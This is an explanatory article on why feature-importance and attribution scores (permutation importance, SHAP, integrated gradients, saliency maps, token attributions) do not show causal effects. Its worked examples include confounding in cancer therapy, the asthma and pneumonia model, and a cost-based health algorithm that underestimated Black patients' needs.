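A confounder influences both a feature and the outcome. For example, disease stage affects both a cancer patient's treatment and survival. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfoundingSHAP* that targeted cancer therapies often improve survival, but doctors are more likely to prescribe them to patients with advanced disease. Suppose a therapy extends every patient's life by two months, and advanced disease shortens life by ten. If 80% of treated patients and 40% of untreated patients have advanced disease,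 treated patients live two months less on average than untreated patients. A model trained without disease stage would therefore use the therapy to predict earlier death.

Brockschmidt and colleagues use Shapley values to divide the confounding bias. They take the observed difference between treated and untreated patients, here −2 months, and subtract the true effect of 2 months. The result, −4 months, is the bias, and in this example they attribute all of it to disease stage. A standard SHAP explanation of the treatment effect would assign disease stage a value of zero, because the therapy helps patients at both stages equally. To calculate the true effect, however, they assume that the analyst has recorded every confounder.

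An effect of an outcome can predict that outcome better than its causes do. In the breakfast example, high glucose is an effect of diabetes. Skipping breakfast lowers the glucose reading without changing whether the patient has the disease.

A mediator lies on the path from a cause to the outcome. In the last row of the table, x affects Y only through the mediator M. A model that includes M doesn't need x, so permutation importance and LOCO are both zero for x, even though raising x would raise Y. A low score therefore doesn't prove that an intervention would fail. *Causal SHAP* (Ng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar structure for lung cancer, in which smoking lies between a genetic variant and the disease.

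Ng and colleagues' method infers a causal graph from the data and weights each feature's score by its estimated total effect on the outcome, including effects that pass through mediators. A feature with no causal path to the outcome gets zero. The method would credit x in the last row if the graph is right. The algorithm that infers the graph tests which variables remain associated once others are known, but these tests often cannot determine the direction of an arrow. The algorithm could not distinguish the first row from the third. In the breakfast example, neither feature has a causal path to diabetes, so the formula for the weights would divide zero by zero.

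### Variables that nobody recorded

A feature's score also depends on which other variables are in the dataset. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (Donnelly, Katta and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with data from the credit-scoring company FICO on 10,459 people, used to predict whether a person will repay a line of credit within two years. The researchers calculated the range of permutation importance across all near-optimal models, known as the Rashomon set, and allowed for sampling error.

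When the only feature was the percentage of a person's credit accounts with a balance owing, its importance was clearly above zero. As more features were added, the interval for its importance widened or shifted until it included zero. An analyst would have reported this percentage as a reliable predictor from a table with few features, but not from one with more. In contrast, the External Risk Estimate, a score that banks often buy from outside agencies, remained important with all the recorded features included.

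But the FICO data do not include income, which might replace the External Risk Estimate. Donnelly and colleagues' method, UNIVERSE, calculates how far a missing variable could change a score. Suppose income is either low or high. The best predictions would then use one function of the recorded features for people with low incomes and another for people with high incomes. The analyst doesn't know these functions, but assumes that neither would have a loss above some limit if applied to everyone, so both belong to the set of all models within that limit. The method finds the lowest and highest importance in this set, then widens the range to allow for sampling error and differences between the income groups.

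The best model for the credit data had an error rate of 29%. When Donnelly and colleagues raised the error limit to 32%, the range of importance for the External Risk Estimate included zero, even if they assumed that importance did not differ between the groups. They conclude that more interpretable features could easily replace the estimate. This conclusion is too strong, because a range that includes zero means only that the data cannot rule out a replacement.

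In tests on four partly synthetic data sets, the ranges contained the true importance at least as often as intended, but the researchers gave the method the correct limit and the correct difference between groups. A bank would have to guess both, since they depend on the variable it did not record.

Recording more variables can raise a score. In the suppressor example, x2 has an importance of 0 when it is the only feature and 2 when x1 is also available. Recording more variables also does not always bring a score closer to a causal effect, because an added variable may be a mediator or a collider.

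### When reliance depends on treatment effects

Under strong assumptions, permutation importance does have a causal meaning. Fisher and colleagues prove this for a treatment T, which equals 1 for patients who receive it and 0 for those who don't. C stands for the patient's characteristics before treatment, Y₁ for the outcome the patient would have with the treatment, and Y₀ for the outcome without it.

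The result requires that, among patients with the same characteristics, treatment is unrelated to Y₁ and Y₀. In other words, the analyst has recorded every confounder. Each kind of patient must also have some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of going without. Finally, the loss is squared error and the model is f₀, the true average outcome for every combination of T and C. The ratio form of permutation importance is then

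> MR(f₀) = 1 + Var(T) / E[Var(Y | T, C)] × Σ over t = 0, 1 of { E[Y₁ − Y₀ | T = t]² + Var(CATE(C) | T = t) }

CATE(C), the conditional average treatment effect, is the average effect among patients with characteristics C. The first term in the braces is the squared average effect, and the second is the variation in the effect between different kinds of patient. Var(T) depends on how many patients receive the treatment. The denominator is the variation in the outcome that T and C do not explain.

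Suppose a trial has equal numbers of men and women and gives a treatment to a random half of the patients. The treatment raises a health score by 2 in men and lowers it by 2 in women, and the unexplained variance is 1. The average effect is zero, but the variance of the effect is 4. Var(T) is 0.25, so the ratio is 1 + 0.25 × (4 + 4) = 3. Shuffling the treatment column triples the loss because the model's prediction for each patient depends on whether that patient received the treatment.

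A treatment that helped everyone by 2 would also have a ratio of 3, as would one that harmed everyone by 2. The formula squares the effects, so the score cannot show whether a treatment is beneficial, harmful or a mixture of the two. The score also depends on how common the treatment is. If only 1% of patients received it, the ratio would fall to 1.08, although its effects had not changed. Even in this ideal setting, a hospital could not choose between treatments by comparing their scores.

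A trained model is also only an estimate of f₀. The first two assumptions often fail in records of ordinary care, because doctors choose treatments for reasons the records may not include and may treat every patient of a certain kind the same way.

### Asthma and pneumonia

Rich Caruana and colleagues described a well-known example in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned from a real pattern in the data that patients with asthma were less likely to die. Doctors regarded asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia patients, so they often sent those who had it straight to intensive care, where the treatment lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

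> asthma → intensive care → survival

A neural network was the most accurate model, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients because it might have learned the same asthma pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later found the asthma pattern in a more transparent model, which graphs each feature's contribution so that doctors can inspect and correct it.

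The prediction of lower risk was accurate as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients the same way. Using it to decide admissions would have been dangerous, because sending these patients home would have removed the reason for their low risk. To decide whom to treat, a hospital needs to know how much treatment would change each patient's risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that 8% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die without it, while 11% of other patients die in an ordinary ward and 10% would die in intensive care. Ranking patients by predicted risk puts the others first, even though intensive care saves 17 lives per 100 asthma patients and only 1 per 100 of the others.

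Brockschmidt and colleagues note that medicine distinguishes prognostic variables, which are associated with the outcome, from predictive variables, which indicate who will respond differently to a treatment. An importance score for a model of mortality mainly identifies prognostic variables. If every asthma patient received intensive care, the records would contain no data on how such patients fare without it, which would violate the second of Fisher and colleagues' assumptions.

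A permutation score would probably not have exposed the problem. It would have shown only that the model relied on asthma, which would have reassured doctors who thought asthma dangerous. The doctors noticed the error because they could see the direction of the effect.

### Scores as a source of hypotheses

Donnelly and colleagues observe that scientists use importance scores to generate new hypotheses and to decide which features are worth collecting. The scores help because researchers with thousands of genes or blood values cannot run an experiment on each, and a model can detect combinations of features that they would not think to test. A false lead wastes one follow-up study, which may be worth risking to find a cause that nobody suspected.

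A high score also has fairly few possible explanations, and researchers can test many of them. If the feature has no association with the outcome on its own, it may be a suppressor or part of an interaction. If researchers measured it before the outcome occurred, it is less likely to be an effect, although a disease can alter blood values long before a diagnosis. They can also look for common causes of the feature and the outcome, and measure them. If they can ethically change the feature, a randomised experiment can determine whether doing so changes the outcome. Even a suppressor can be useful to find, because it reveals a source of error in another measurement.

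Researchers who test only the highest-scoring features will miss causes that act through a recorded mediator. They may also accept the scores that fit their expectations. Wilming and colleagues warn that a pathologist given an importance map of a tissue image may look for familiar patterns and ignore the rest, which could reinforce a false belief. Testing a hypothesis on new data offers some protection against chance findings, but a confounded association will usually appear in the new data too.

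Deciding which features to collect requires much weaker assumptions. In the suppressor example, recording x2 lowers the average squared error from 0.5 to 0. A laboratory that wants accurate predictions has good reason to keep measuring x2, as long as the relationship between x1 and x2 stays the same.

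## What scores show in image and language models

The features in the earlier examples, such as income or blood glucose, each mean something on their own. In an image classifier, the features are the brightness of each pixel, and in a language model they are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A photograph of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, none of which shows a dog by itself. Neighbouring pixels usually have almost the same brightness, so LOCO would be close to zero for nearly every pixel, even though the pixels together determine the prediction.

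A word carries more meaning than a pixel, but its meaning depends on the words around it. In a film review, "not" and "bad" both sound negative, but "not bad" is favourable. Deleting a word often leaves a text that nobody would write. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan warn in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that changing individual pixels can likewise force an image model to extrapolate.

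### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient scores avoid large changes to the input. The gradient for a pixel is the rate at which the model's output, such as its score for "dog", changes when that pixel becomes slightly brighter and the others stay the same. Software can calculate the gradients for all pixels in one backward pass through the network and display them as a heat map, called a saliency map. In a language model, each token enters as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the software combines the gradients for those numbers into one score for the token. Many analysts also multiply the gradient by the input's value. In a linear model, this product is the coefficient times the value, which is the local score from the first section.

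Gradients fail where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a network with one feature:

> f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output to 0.

To solve this problem, they proposed integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path. The analyst first chooses a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The software then creates a series of inputs that lead in equal steps from the baseline to the real input. For a photograph, these are copies that gradually brighten from black. It averages each feature's gradient over the series and multiplies the average by the feature's distance from its baseline value:

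> IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xⱼ ] dα

With a baseline of 0, x moves from 0 to 2 in the example. The gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the outputs for the real input and the baseline, so an analyst can check whether the software has taken enough steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5%, although they used up to 1,000 for a translation system.

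"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced integrated gradients, recommends a baseline that contains no signal and for which the model's output is close to zero. For text it uses all-zero embeddings, which do not correspond to any real text. The choice of baseline affects the scores. With a black baseline, a black pixel already equals its baseline value, so its score is zero however the model uses it. If a classifier recognises crows by their black feathers, the fully black pixels in those feathers still score zero.

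Integrated gradients can also disagree with Shapley values when both use the same baseline. For example, a function might output the smaller of two features, x1 and x2. If the input is (1, 3) and the baseline is (0, 0), integrated gradients assign the whole output of 1 to x1, because x1 is the smaller feature all along the path from the baseline to the input. The Shapley values are 0.5 each. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective, but they also argue that their method is the only one of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and they prove corrected versions.

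The scores did help Sundararajan and colleagues find faults in models. In a network for screening molecules, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which led the researchers to a flaw in the network's design. They also found that a model that classifies questions treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

### The weight-randomisation test

Researchers at first judged saliency maps largely by eye, and a map that outlined the bird in a photograph looked convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether such maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers, so the network could no longer recognise anything, and checked whether the maps changed.

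"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, and smaller networks that classify handwritten digits or items of clothing. The first test randomised each network layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the new saliency map with the original after each step. The second test shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorised more than 95% of these labels, though they could still only guess the labels of new images.

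| Method | How it makes the map | When the weights became random |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the output for each pixel | The map changed |
| GradCAM | Gradients at the last convolutional layer, which give a coarse map | The map changed |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | The map hardly changed |
| Guided GradCAM | GradCAM multiplied by guided backpropagation | The map hardly changed |
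| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Gradients multiplied by the input or its distance from a baseline | The signs changed, but the outline remained |

For the methods in the last row, the rank correlation between the old and new scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs, as many displays do, the maps remained similar, and the shape of a bird was still visible after several steps. This happens because of multiplying by the input. In an image of a white digit on black, the background scores zero whatever the weights are, so the digit remains visible. The maps from guided backpropagation strongly resembled the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained network.

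Two later papers, both from 2021, qualified these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* found that the maps changed for every tested method that leaves the gradients unmodified. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* showed that the outcome depends on the images. It used pictures with more than one object and trained networks of the same design to classify different objects in them. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation then highlighted the object that determined the label. A picture with a single object is probably a poor test, because the object's outline looks like a sensible explanation for any network.

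Passing the test is also only weak evidence in a method's favour. A program that used the network's weights to generate random numbers would pass, because its map would change whenever the weights did.

### Looking for a cue that nobody has mentioned

Developers often use saliency maps to check whether a model relies on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted such cues so that they knew the right answer. They used hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays and photographs of dog breeds. They added a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class. They counted a network as relying on the cue if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as sound if it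 moved fewer than 10%.

They then compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the cue, using a measure of visual similarity. Values of 0.5 to 0.7 indicate moderate similarity, values above 0.75 indicate high similarity, and two random images score close to 0. These are the results for the tag:

| Task and network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
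|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, sound | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, sound | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

(SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.) The maps highlighted a visible tag both when the network relied on the tag and when it ignored it. For dog breeds, the gradient maps of the sound network were closer to the ideal. A developer who saw a bright tag on one of these maps therefore could not conclude that the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

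A developer who doesn't know about the cue may have only images without it. On such images, the similarity between the maps of a faulty network and a sound one was 0.32 to 0.42 for every method except guided backpropagation, where it was 0.64 to 0.75. The first range is low, so the maps did differ. However, the developer has no sound network to compare with, and the difference would not identify a missing tag as the cause.

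Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). They told one group about possible spurious cues. Among people who were not told, those who saw only the predictions gave the faulty classifier a median of 4, and those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, so the maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. People who were told about the cues and saw SmoothGrad maps also gave it a median of 3. Only people who were told about the cues and used a method that tests for a named concept rejected the classifier, with a median of 2.

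*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to measure whether explanations reveal an unknown cue, and reaches a more favourable conclusion about some of them. But better scores may not be enough. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 participants highlighted time series, such as sensor readings, and asked them to predict how a classifier would label each one. The highlights were designed to be 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% correct. Even with fully correct highlights, only some participants predicted well above chance.

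### A limit on scores that add up

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of scores can't reliably show how a model's output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay the same. An applicant might want to know this about a loan decision, or an auditor about a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem covers scores with two properties:

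- A score is complete if the scores of all features add up to the model's output for this case minus its average output over the baseline.
- A score is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. With only one feature, completeness alone fixes the score. For integrated gradients with a baseline of 0, it is f(x) − f(0). Three models can then have the same score at x = 2 but respond differently to a small increase in x:

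| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Integrated gradients | Gradient at 2 | If x rises slightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | Output rises |
| 2x up to x = 1, then 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | No change |
| 4x up to x = 1, then 6 − 2x | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 | Output falls |

The score depends on the difference between the model's outputs at two distant points, while the question is about the slope near one of them, x. Because the score is linear, a feature with its own separate function is scored as if it were alone, so the argument also applies to models with many features. We can give such a feature any score we like by changing its function away from x, without changing how the model behaves near x.

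Suppose an auditor decides from the score alone whether a model responds to a feature. Sensitivity is the auditor's chance of detecting a model that does respond, and specificity is the chance of clearing one that does not, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

> specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

No rule based on these scores guarantees an auditor better results than tossing a coin, which would give a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.5. The proof requires a class of models flexible enough to include such bends, as neural networks are, and a baseline that includes values outside the range of changes in question. It does not apply to linear models, for which the scores give the right answer. The plain gradient also gives the right answer if the change is small enough.

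This is a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce such models. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets, five of tables and three of images. They took 20 test cases, moved one feature by up to 10% of its range, and recorded how the output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted the results little better than guessing in almost every experiment. On tables, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, every method did about as well as guessing, but each feature there was a single pixel. The image results are therefore weak evidence about whether a map can locate a watermark that covers hundreds of pixels.

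Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users define the question precisely and then answer it by running the model many times on altered inputs. To find out whether a watermark matters, an auditor would change it and observe the output. Their guarantee assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. In their example, an auditor wants at least a 90% chance of detecting that a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. By their formula, this takes 5 runs for one feature, but about 20,000 for ten features that may matter in combination. The auditor must also already suspect the watermark, whereas a saliency map can suggest where to look, as the name "charles" did.

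### Tests on language models

Researchers usually test token scores by hiding the highest-scoring tokens and measuring how far the probability of the model's answer falls. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) applied this test to the openly available model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Several standard methods were competitive with the paper's new method on factual questions and reading comprehension, where the answer depends on one short stretch of text.

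Hiding tokens creates unnatural text, and the test can also favour a method just because its scores are larger. In one version, each token stays in the text with a probability equal to its score. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) points out that a method with larger scores then keeps more of the text. If one method's scores average 0.8 and another's average 0.4, the first keeps twice as many tokens on average, even if both rank the tokens identically. The paper rescales the scores so that every method keeps the same expected amount of information.

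A stronger test uses texts in which the researchers know which words matter. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) measured how well each method's scores matched the relevant words in a curated set of texts that included distracting material. HETA scored at least 4.2 on every model tested, including Llama-3.1 70B, while the methods based on gradients and attention had negative scores. (Attention weights control how much a language model draws on each earlier token.) This suggests that distractors can seriously mislead the usual methods. But the researchers tested their own method on texts they had selected, so the size of its advantage needs independent confirmation.

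Planting a cue gives researchers more control. In an experiment from *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026), every text in one class contained the name "John", and every text in the other had a random word in its place. The study used layer-wise relevance propagation to score the words. This method passes the model's output back through the network and divides it among the input words. The evidence for the second class is the absence of "John", which a method that scores only the words present cannot highlight. In this class, the highest average scores seemed to fall at the beginning and end of the sentences and around the replaced word, and the scores agreed less from one training run to the next than in the first class. A reader who saw only these scores would look for a meaningful word in the text, though there isn't one.

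Researchers can also test scores on prompts where they know which example is most helpful. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) includes a prompt with ten examples that each pair a word with a number, followed by a word to complete. The most helpful example is the only one that uses the same word. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the scores give part of the credit to that reasoning instead of the examples. The study concludes that conventional methods do not transfer easily to such settings.

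Token scores answer some questions better when they compare two possible answers. To explain why a model wrote "are" instead of "is", an analyst can score each word by its effect on the difference between the model's scores for the two verbs. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) used this principle to build a benchmark of 29,000 samples, which treats the subject of the sentence as the correct explanation for the verb. The subject does determine the verb grammatically, but a model could take the plural from another word. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied the same kind of comparison to real failures on common benchmarks, contrasting the model's wrong token with the right one. The scores were informative in some cases, but the researchers do not consider the method universally applicable.

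Another approach is to train the model on text with some words masked. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls a score faithful only if it predicts the effect of a change within a stated tolerance, and only for changes that were included in the model's training. A model trained with masked words doesn't have to extrapolate when an analyst masks one, but this approach doesn't help with a model that someone else has already trained.

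Analysts can also score whole passages. If a language model answers a question from twenty documents, removing one leaves a natural prompt, and the change in the answer's probability is easy to interpret. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) notes that average attention weights were a good shortcut for some models but not others. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few runs are needed to approximate the effect of removing each passage. But two documents that contain the same fact may both score close to zero, as duplicate features do under LOCO.

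## How changing the loss changes the ranking

A loss compares predictions with a particular outcome, so changing the outcome can change how permutation importance and LOCO rank the features, even if the model and the features stay the same. This matters when people train a model to predict one thing and use it for another. For example, a hospital that wants to find the patients who most need care might instead predict what each patient will cost next year and offer extra care to those with the highest predictions.

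### The same model measured against cost and need

Take the model f = 3·x1 + x2 from the first section again, with independent features of mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose that it predicts patients' costs perfectly, but that their need for care is x1 + 4·x2. Both quantities are relative to the average patient, so they can be negative. If each feature is either +1 or −1, there are four equally frequent cases:

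| x1 | x2 | Cost, and the model's prediction | Need | Need minus prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 2 | −3 | −5 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 5 |
| −1 | −1 | −4 | −5 | −1 |

When error is measured against cost, permutation importance is 18 for x1 and 2 for x2. When it is measured against need, the model's average squared error is 13 before any shuffling. Shuffling x1 raises it to 19, and shuffling x2 raises it to 21. The scores are therefore 6 for x1 and 8 for x2, so x2 ranks first.

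To derive the general rule, write βⱼ for a feature's coefficient in the model and γⱼ for its coefficient in the target, which here is need. As in the derivation for linear models in the second section, the rise in squared error after a shuffle has two terms. The first still averages 2·βⱼ² for a feature of variance 1. The second is 2·e·βⱼ·(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ), where e is the target minus the prediction, and it vanished there because the model was a least-squares fit to the target. With need as the target, however, e contains (γⱼ − βⱼ)·xⱼ, and the second term averages 2·βⱼ·(γⱼ − βⱼ). The sum is

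> PI(j) = 2·βⱼ·γⱼ

For independent features of variance 1, the score is twice the product of the feature's coefficients in the model and in the target, so x1 scores 2 × 3 × 1 = 6 and x2 scores 2 × 1 × 4 = 8. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre, 2013) proves a formula that also covers correlated features. The score is twice the covariance between the outcome and the feature's term in the model, minus twice the sum of the covariances between that term and the model's other terms. The proof assumes that the model gives the true average outcome, but for a linear model the same algebra works with any target.

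The product is negative when the two coefficients have opposite signs. If need were x1 − x2, the score of x2 would be −2, so shuffling x2 would improve the predictions of need. The score would still be +2 if the loss were measured against cost.

LOCO changes even more. If we delete x1 and retrain the model on cost, the new model is x2, and the average squared error against need falls from 13 to 10. The hospital would therefore identify need better without x1, the feature that matters most for predicting cost.

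| Score | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, against cost | 18 | 2 |
| Permutation importance, against need | 6 | 8 |
| LOCO, against cost | 9 | 1 |
| LOCO, retrained on cost and measured against need | −3 | 7 |
| Local Shapley value | 3·x1 | x2 |

The local Shapley values are the same for either target, but they still depend indirectly on the choice to train on cost, because a model trained on need would have had different coefficients.

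### Keeping the target and changing the penalty

Changing how the loss penalises errors often affects the ranking less than changing the target does. *AICO* (2025) scores features by replacing their values with a reference value. In one of its experiments, absolute error and squared error gave different scores but the same ranking. The paper describes this as unsurprising, since both losses measure prediction error.

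The ranking can still change if one feature has a large effect on only a few patients. Suppose that cost is x1 + x2, where x1 is +1 or −1 equally often, while x2 is 0 for 98% of patients, +10 for 1% and −10 for 1%. For a perfect model, the permutation importance under squared error is 2 for x1 and 4 for x2. Under absolute error, it is 1 for x1 and about 0.4 for x2. Squared error ranks x2 first because it gives much more weight to the few patients with very large errors.

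A similar problem arises when a model predicts a rare disease. If 1% of patients have the disease and the model classifies almost everyone as healthy, shuffling a feature may hardly change the error rate. *An AUC-based permutation variable importance measure for random forests* (Janitza, Strobl and Boulesteix, 2013) proposes measuring the drop in AUC instead. AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it.

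The ranking also depends on whose errors enter the average. A feature that reduces the loss by 10 for 2% of patients, and does nothing for the rest, scores only 0.2 overall, so it ranks below a feature that reduces everyone's loss by 0.5. *Cost-Aware Agentic Feature Optimization System for Fleet-Scale Ranking Models* (2026) describes a commercial system that can train and score on a small group of valuable users, such as those who bring in the most revenue, to find features that would rank low when scored across all users. A health service could do the same for a small group of patients, but it would first have to know which group to examine.

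### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a model of this kind, a commercial algorithm that hospitals in the United States have used to select patients for programmes that give people with complex health problems extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this type assess about 200 million people in the country each year.

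The researchers obtained the algorithm's scores for primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, along with the patients' insurance claims, diagnoses and laboratory results. Their main sample included 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White. The hospital automatically put patients with scores above the 97th percentile forward for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

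At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia than White patients with the same score. To estimate the effect on selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the share of Black patients in the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%. An actual algorithm might not reach that share, because the simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which would not be available to an algorithm in advance.

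The algorithm did not use race as an input. It used the previous year's claims to predict a patient's total medical costs, and its predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so a model that predicts costs accurately will underestimate the needs of Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, difficulty in reaching care, mistrust and discrimination may all contribute to this difference in costs.

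They then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target: total costs, avoidable costs (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The table shows what share of each total came from the patients each model placed above the 97th percentile, and what share of those patients were Black.

| Target in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
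|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from total costs to chronic conditions almost doubled the share of Black patients. Doctors' judgement had corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, and the share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

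The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target from future cost to an index that combined predictions of health and cost, this excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same inputs and training process, so the improvement came from changing the target.

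Chronic conditions are also an imperfect measure of need. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, so the true gap could be larger. The hospital also had to assume that the sickest patients benefit most from the programme, a causal claim that neither costs nor diagnoses establish.

### Features that help to predict the wrong outcome

Developers often include every available feature on the grounds that extra information cannot hurt. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that it can when the training target is a proxy, meaning a recorded outcome that stands in for the one that matters. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, Z the feature in question and X the other features. Ŷ is the best prediction of Y′ from X and Z. Adding Z changes the average squared error against the true outcome by

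> E[Var(Y′ | X)] − E[Var(Y′ | X, Z)] − 2·E[Cov(Ŷ, Y | X)]

The first two terms together are the LOCO score of Z against the proxy. The better a feature predicts the proxy, the more including it raises the error against need, unless the last term offsets the increase. For x1 in the example, the formula gives 9 − 2 × 3 = 3, so including x1 raises the error from 10 to 13.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, when a model trained on a proxy is linear in a feature, dropping that feature improves predictions of the true outcome whenever its associations with the proxy and the true outcome have opposite signs, given the other features. Their main example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but only one lives in a heavily policed area. That person probably committed fewer offences to get the same record, and may therefore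 be less likely to offend again, but is still more likely to be arrested. Adding the area to the model improves its predictions of arrest but can worsen its predictions of crime. The researchers tested this on 25,918 felony cases, but they had to simulate the offences because nobody records all of them. Whether adding the area helped or hurt depended on the relationship they assumed between area and crime.

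Zanger-Tishler and colleagues also used the synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released in place of real patient records to protect privacy. They trained two models to predict future costs, one with all 150 predictors and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size they tested, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, and more Black patients. An analyst who chose predictors by their LOCO scores for predicting cost could easily have kept the ones that made the model worse at finding these patients.

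### Why people ask for explanations

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) argues that people want explanations when a model's formal objective does not match the real consequences of using it. Standard accuracy measures require only the predictions and the correct answers. People who know a model's accuracy but still ask how it works probably care about something the measure leaves out. One example is a hiring algorithm, which should serve productivity, ethics and legality. Developers could add ethics and legality to the training objective if they could write them as simple functions.

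Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, make a similar argument and call the problem incompleteness. They distinguish it from uncertainty, which developers can measure and often reduce with more data. A hospital with ten times as many records could predict cost more precisely, but it would still not be predicting need. One of their examples is a clinical system that aims to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. They also note that sorting post by postcode needs no explanation, because the task is well understood and people trust the results. *Importance of Interpretability*, part of an online guide to the subject, applies the argument to a bank that wants to avoid defaults and must not discriminate, but whose loss covers only defaults.

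The argument explains many requests for explanations, but probably not all. A rejected applicant may want to check whether the bank used the wrong income figure, and a scientist may simply be curious. Both would have reason to ask even if the loss were complete, so a request for an explanation suggests, but does not prove, that the loss omits something.

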